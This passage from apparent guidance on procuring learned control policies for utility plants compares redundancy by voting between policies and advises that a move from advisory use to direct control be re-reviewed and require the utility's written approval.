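| Voting between separate policies | Feasible for a few critical functions with an automatic backup | Unrealistic, and a hand-written backup schedule is simpler | Feasible at some large plants, usually at a planned shutdown |

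Signing is usually enough for advisory policies, because a trained operator still makes the decision. A plant operator that moves from advice to direct control should treat the change as a new purchase and review the safeguards again, even if the weights stay the same. The switch may take only one changed setting in the software, so the contract should require the utility's written approval for it.
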